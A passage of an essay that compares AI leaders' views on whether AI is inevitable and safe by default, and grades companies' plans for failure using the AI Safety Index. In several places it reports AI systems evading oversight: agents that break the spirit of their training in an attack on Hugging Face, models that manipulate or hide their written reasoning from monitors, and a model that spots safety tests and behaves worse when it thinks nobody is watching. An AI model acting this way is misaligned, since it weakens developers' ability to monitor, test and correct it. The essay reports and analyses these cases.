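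A company that thinks AI will arrive whatever it does has good reason to prepare, for instance by speeding up alignment research or helping hospitals detect new pathogens. It has little reason to plan for stopping, since it expects others to carry on. A company that expects good results by default only needs to fix faults as customers find them, and it will see most delays as a waste.

Safety work matters much more if a good outcome depends on choices than if it is certain. One choice is not to build the most dangerous systems, and a company can dismiss that option only if it is sure somebody else would build them anyway.

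A company that thinks the world needs it to lead AI development has to treat its own success as part of safety. Sales, recruits and a technical lead all seem to make the world safer, and a precaution that would make the company lose its lead can look dangerous. This belief is convenient for the company and almost impossible to check, because nobody knows what would have happened without the company. It could still be true, since a careful company may attract researchers and customers who would otherwise have gone to a careless one.

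### Who believes what

Marc Andreessen's views on where technology leads are at the opposite extreme from those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, however careful its developers were.

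All three nevertheless think that people could stop AI. Andreessen attacks regulators because he fears they will slow it down, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence because they think a ban could work. The belief that AI will arrive regardless is more common among the people who build it, whose views fall between these extremes.

Several texts from the companies show how they combine the four claims. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the company's strategy when it was two years old. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* followed in 2024. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers, and he returned to them that November in his second essay on pacing. In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why he thought the industry would soon have to slow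 down.

| Text | Will AI arrive regardless? | Good by default? | Do results depend on choices? | Do they depend on this company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | No, regulators could slow it | Yes | Mainly on leaving developers free | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Probably | Unknown | Yes, unless safety proves very easy | Partly |
| Altman, 2024 | Yes | Nearly | Partly | Implied |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No, governments could ban it | No, fatal by default | Only on whether anyone builds it | No |
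| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Not a main point |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | If the present path continues | No | Yes | Partly |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes, a halt is infeasible | No | Yes | Yes |

### Altman's confidence

Of the company leaders, Altman comes closest to treating a good outcome as certain. In a 2024 essay quoted by Axios, he wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." He also mentioned dangers, including wars over scarce computing power, but was confident that people would solve them. In practice, this confidence may have much the same effect as believing there are no problems to solve, because someone who is sure of success has little reason to spend money preparing for failure.

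Altman gave a different argument in July 2025, when the podcaster Theo Von asked him whether AI should slow down. According to Fortune (2025), he said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, somebody else would, and the people who cared most about AI's social consequences might then lose control of its future. This combines the beliefs that AI will arrive regardless and that OpenAI is a better company than its rivals to build it.

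### "Turbulent and inevitable"

Amodei wrote in January both that AI would arrive and that people's choices still mattered. He described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that its creation probably became inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. He wrote that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast.

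Amodei was much less certain about the results. He wrote that people could still build a good society or end in "slavery and destruction", and that their own character and resolve would decide which. He thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. He also rejected the claim that disaster is inevitable, and even the milder claim that something will go wrong by default.

People who think disaster is likely usually argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI trained to pursue many different goals may learn to seek power in general and eventually take it from people. Amodei objected that this is plausible but unproven, because researchers have repeatedly failed to predict how models will apply what they learn in training. He added that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text and don't necessarily pursue one narrow goal.

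The same unpredictability worries Amodei. A model that has read many stories about rebellious machines might expect that it should rebel. Another might conclude that it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. He can therefore think a company should make significant sacrifices to prevent disaster without believing that disaster is likely.

Amodei was more willing to trust a simple argument about politics. He inferred from AI's economic and military value, and from the lack of any way to enforce an agreement, that nobody could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. But how governments would react to a shared danger is also hard to predict. Amodei warned that believing in certain doom can be self-fulfilling. Believing that a slowdown is impossible can be self-fulfilling too, because leaders who are sure their rivals will refuse may never ask them. In January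 he allowed only for a "slight moderation" in pace, which he thought democracies could safely make if they kept advanced chips from autocracies, but by September he wanted an understanding with those governments.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic expected AI to have an enormous effect on the world but wrote that "we aren't confident it will go well". The company described three possibilities for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and what it would do in each.

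In the optimistic scenario, methods that already existed, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, would mostly be enough. The main dangers would then be misuse, unemployment and shifts in international power, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with them. In an intermediate scenario, AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. Anthropic would find safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with others.

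In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety methods don't work and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop development. If the problem turned out to be almost, but not quite, unsolvable, the company might instead support halting AI progress while researchers worked on it.

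Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and concluded that it should always assume it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is the closest any of the companies' texts comes to treating success as uncertain. It also fitted the company's behaviour at the time. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but put safety research ahead of releasing it, and released it to the public only once other companies' models had nearly caught up.

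Anthropic did not say what evidence would be sufficient, or what result would show that safety was insoluble. It intended its research to make the largest difference in the intermediate scenario, where the problem is neither easy nor impossible. That is a sensible way to choose projects, since there is less to gain in the other scenarios. But it also gives staff a reason to keep believing they are in the intermediate scenario, where their work matters most and they can keep building.

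### OpenAI's account of what is failing

Pachocki is more specific about how current safety methods might fail. He distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to accomplish its task, from value alignment, in which it acts on good principles even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run and describes weaknesses in both main ways of training it.

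Developers can reward a model for behaving well while it practises tasks. This works in ordinary cases, but it depends on training having covered situations similar enough to those the model meets later. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. Developers can also include good examples in the text a model learns from, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it may learn to bend its principles to justify whatever achieves the goal.

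OpenAI has mainly looked for such problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers often have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any of it down.

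OpenAI's chief scientist concluded in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that everyone would have to make "a conscious choice" about how to proceed. He left the benefits of AI to a paragraph near the end and said that most of the attention should go to the next few years. The essay was not obviously the reason for OpenAI's pause two weeks later, but he had already accepted that the company might have to stop.

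Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He also says that greatly accelerating such research, especially in the short term, isn't the right thing for researchers to do collectively. These views are compatible, just as a fisherman can want limits on everyone's catch and keep fishing until the limits exist. But OpenAI is still helping to bring about a future that its chief scientist says nobody is prepared for, because he thinks the company needs to be at the frontier to influence what happens.

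### Dice and choices

In November, Amodei criticised people who liken building AI to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the probability depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. In his view, the question was therefore how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

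He is right that the risk isn't fixed. His point also applies to calculations that start from a given probability, such as Jones's 1 per cent a year, because they don't account for how far a company could lower that number first. But it is less reassuring to people who don't build AI. They have no more control over a company's choices than a passenger has over the steering, so those choices are a matter of luck for them. And if many companies can build dangerous systems, the least careful of them may cause a disaster however well the others choose.

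Amodei added that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In the pessimistic scenario from 2023, the only choice that would do this is not to build AI. That scenario appears in his November essay only as a remark in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He again doesn't say what would change his mind.

Anthropic may have learned enough in three years to make the pessimistic scenario less likely. In January, for example, Amodei reported that training Claude in general principles and character seemed to carry over well to new situations. But stopping would also cost the company far more now than in 2023, so outsiders have reason to ask for the evidence.

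Amodei also argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through its Race to the Top. Knowing whether this benefit outweighs the speed Anthropic adds to the field would require comparing the actual industry with one in which its founders had stayed at OpenAI or left AI.

### Why avoiding disaster might not be enough

In January Amodei wrote that there is "a hugely better world on the other side" of the dangers. On this view, humanity can enjoy the benefits once it has survived the dangers. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought dispute this view in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They argue that a truly excellent future is a narrow target, and that most futures without a catastrophe would miss it, including many that would look like paradise to people today.

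One of their reasons is that a single moral mistake can greatly reduce a future's value. A society could end disease and poverty and still treat conscious machines or animals terribly, without its citizens noticing anything wrong. If one mistake can do that much damage, the value of a future is more like a product than a sum. In a simplified example that is not theirs, a future scores 90 per cent on each of ten things that matter. Its average is 90 per cent, but if each failing spoils a tenth of everything else, the future is worth only 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent of the best possible one.

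Their other main reason is that value may keep growing with the resources a civilisation uses well, so the best use of a galaxy might be far better than an ordinary one. People who settled the galaxy in an ordinary way would then miss out on most of what they could have achieved, even if they were all content.

Many readers will object that goodness has diminishing returns. A world without disease, poverty or oppression might already contain most of what matters, in which case many possible futures would achieve most of what matters. Jones makes a similar assumption when he limits how much good extra consumption can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a limit on the value of good things doesn't necessarily mean that many futures would be that good. If there is no similar limit on how much bad things count, a small proportion of suffering in an enormous civilisation could outweigh everything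 good in it.

The objection is convincing for AI companies' nearer promises. A patient who recovers from cancer has gained something very valuable, whatever humanity later does in space. The objection is weaker against the argument about moral mistakes, which applies on Earth and within a lifetime. Even if an AI cured every disease, the outcome would be a failure if the AI also did what Amodei imagines, constantly watching people and telling them what to do and say so that they led "good" lives without freedom or pride in anything they achieved.

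Even if few possible futures are good, a good one isn't necessarily unlikely, because people can aim for it. Their chances of reaching it depend on whether they agree about what a good future is and can correct their mistakes. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are even partly right, a company that takes failure seriously should both prevent catastrophe and avoid decisions that nobody could reverse later, such as giving an AI permanent authority over how people live.

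### Signs that a company plans for failure

A company's safety arrangements are better evidence of whether it treats a good outcome as certain than its leaders' essays are. The clearest signs that it takes the possibility of failure seriously would be a rule about when to stop, a plan for models that remain misaligned despite their training, enough money and staff to carry out that plan, and someone outside the company with the power to veto its decisions.

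The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on many of these points. Seven researchers and policy experts graded them on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the summer's break-ins or the companies' responses. The most relevant category is existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that people might be unable to control. It was the weakest category overall, and no company earned more than a D+.

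| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Findings on planning for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Promises outside audits, but has weakened its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Uses varied outside testers, but its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Has weakened its promise to pause; unclear who could halt a release without the executives |
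| Meta | D+ | F | Has provisions on loss of control, but needs a way to audit its safety framework |
| Z.ai (China) | D− | F | Has some protection against threats from internal use, but no published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− | F | Discloses more about misaligned behaviour than its peers, but has no published framework |
| xAI | F | F | No evidence of a meaningful safety team; no procedure links dangerous test results to releases |
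| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | Leaders play down the most serious risks and describe no strategy for control |

The institute campaigns against the rapid development of superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect a lack of information. The factual findings are more useful than the grades, because readers can check whether a company has published a framework or changed a promise.

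Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about everyday business use, but it doesn't cover a danger people discover after release, when Mistral can no longer withdraw the model.

#### Conditions for stopping

According to the Future of Life Institute, the previous edition of the index, from winter 2025, recorded promises by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to pause development or release if their safeguards could not manage the risks. By June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates OpenAI's policy, which requires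 the company to check that relaxing a safeguard would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

Greater optimism doesn't seem to explain the change, at least at Anthropic. Amodei published his long essay on the dangers of AI in January, around the time the company was revising its policy, and Kaplan justified the revision by pointing to rivals. A company that thinks AI will arrive regardless can admit the outcome is uncertain and still decide that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

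The reviewers also wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to set measurable thresholds. If a policy gives no number, the company can decide after the tests whether its model has reached the danger level. Amodei reasonably answers that Anthropic repeatedly drew lines that seemed important and later turned out to be silly. A company could deal with that by letting outsiders approve changes to its thresholds.

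Even an exact threshold works only if the tests are reliable. Amodei reported in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A company that waits for a bad test result before stopping might therefore never stop for a model that behaves well only during tests.

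#### Plans for failed alignment

In the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the eight companies it covered had an explicit strategy for keeping control of AGI. None had published a numerical limit on the chance that its methods would fail. Google DeepMind had come close to a plan in a long technical report in April 2025. The company proposed two lines of defence, one inside the model and one in the computer systems around it. It also said developers should make a formal argument before each release, showing either that the model was unable to do serious harm or, if it was able to, that they would catch it misbehaving.

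An argument of the second type is a plan for failed alignment, because its premise is that the model may have bad goals. The summer panel criticized the industry's reliance on such methods, objecting that "detection is not prevention". Pachocki's report that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on supports this objection. Still, detection can prevent harm if it comes early enough and somebody acts on it. OpenAI has since built a system for this purpose, designed to halt a job within seconds. The panel had also asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff began using a model widely, and in November the company introduced a review at that stage.

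#### Money and staff

The clearest finding about staffing is that the panel saw no evidence at xAI of a meaningful safety team or continuing work on existential safety. Musk has warned about AI for years, so a leader's fears don't guarantee that his company will employ anyone to address them.

Safety spending is hard to measure at the other companies because the same work can also improve the product. In 2023, Anthropic discussed how training models on people's ratings made them safer but also created economic value, and how researchers argued about whether it "really" counted as safety research. Anthropic's decision in November to move technical staff out of capabilities work is therefore better evidence than a large safety budget, because the company gave up some capabilities work to do it.

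#### Outsiders who can say no

Outsiders can inspect these companies more easily than they can stop them. OpenAI uses many external testers, Anthropic has promised third-party audits, and both agreed in September to admit evaluators. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it, but that doesn't give them a veto. Even inside the companies, it is unclear who could overrule the top executives. The panel recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it could not determine which body at Google DeepMind could independently halt a release.

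Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards that a company has to meet before it continues. Amodei's proposed law would let the American government block a model. Both want someone to be able to overrule their own companies, as one would expect from people who think their companies could be wrong. Anthropic or OpenAI could try this on a small scale without waiting for a law, by signing a contract that lets an outside evaluator delay a release for a few weeks.
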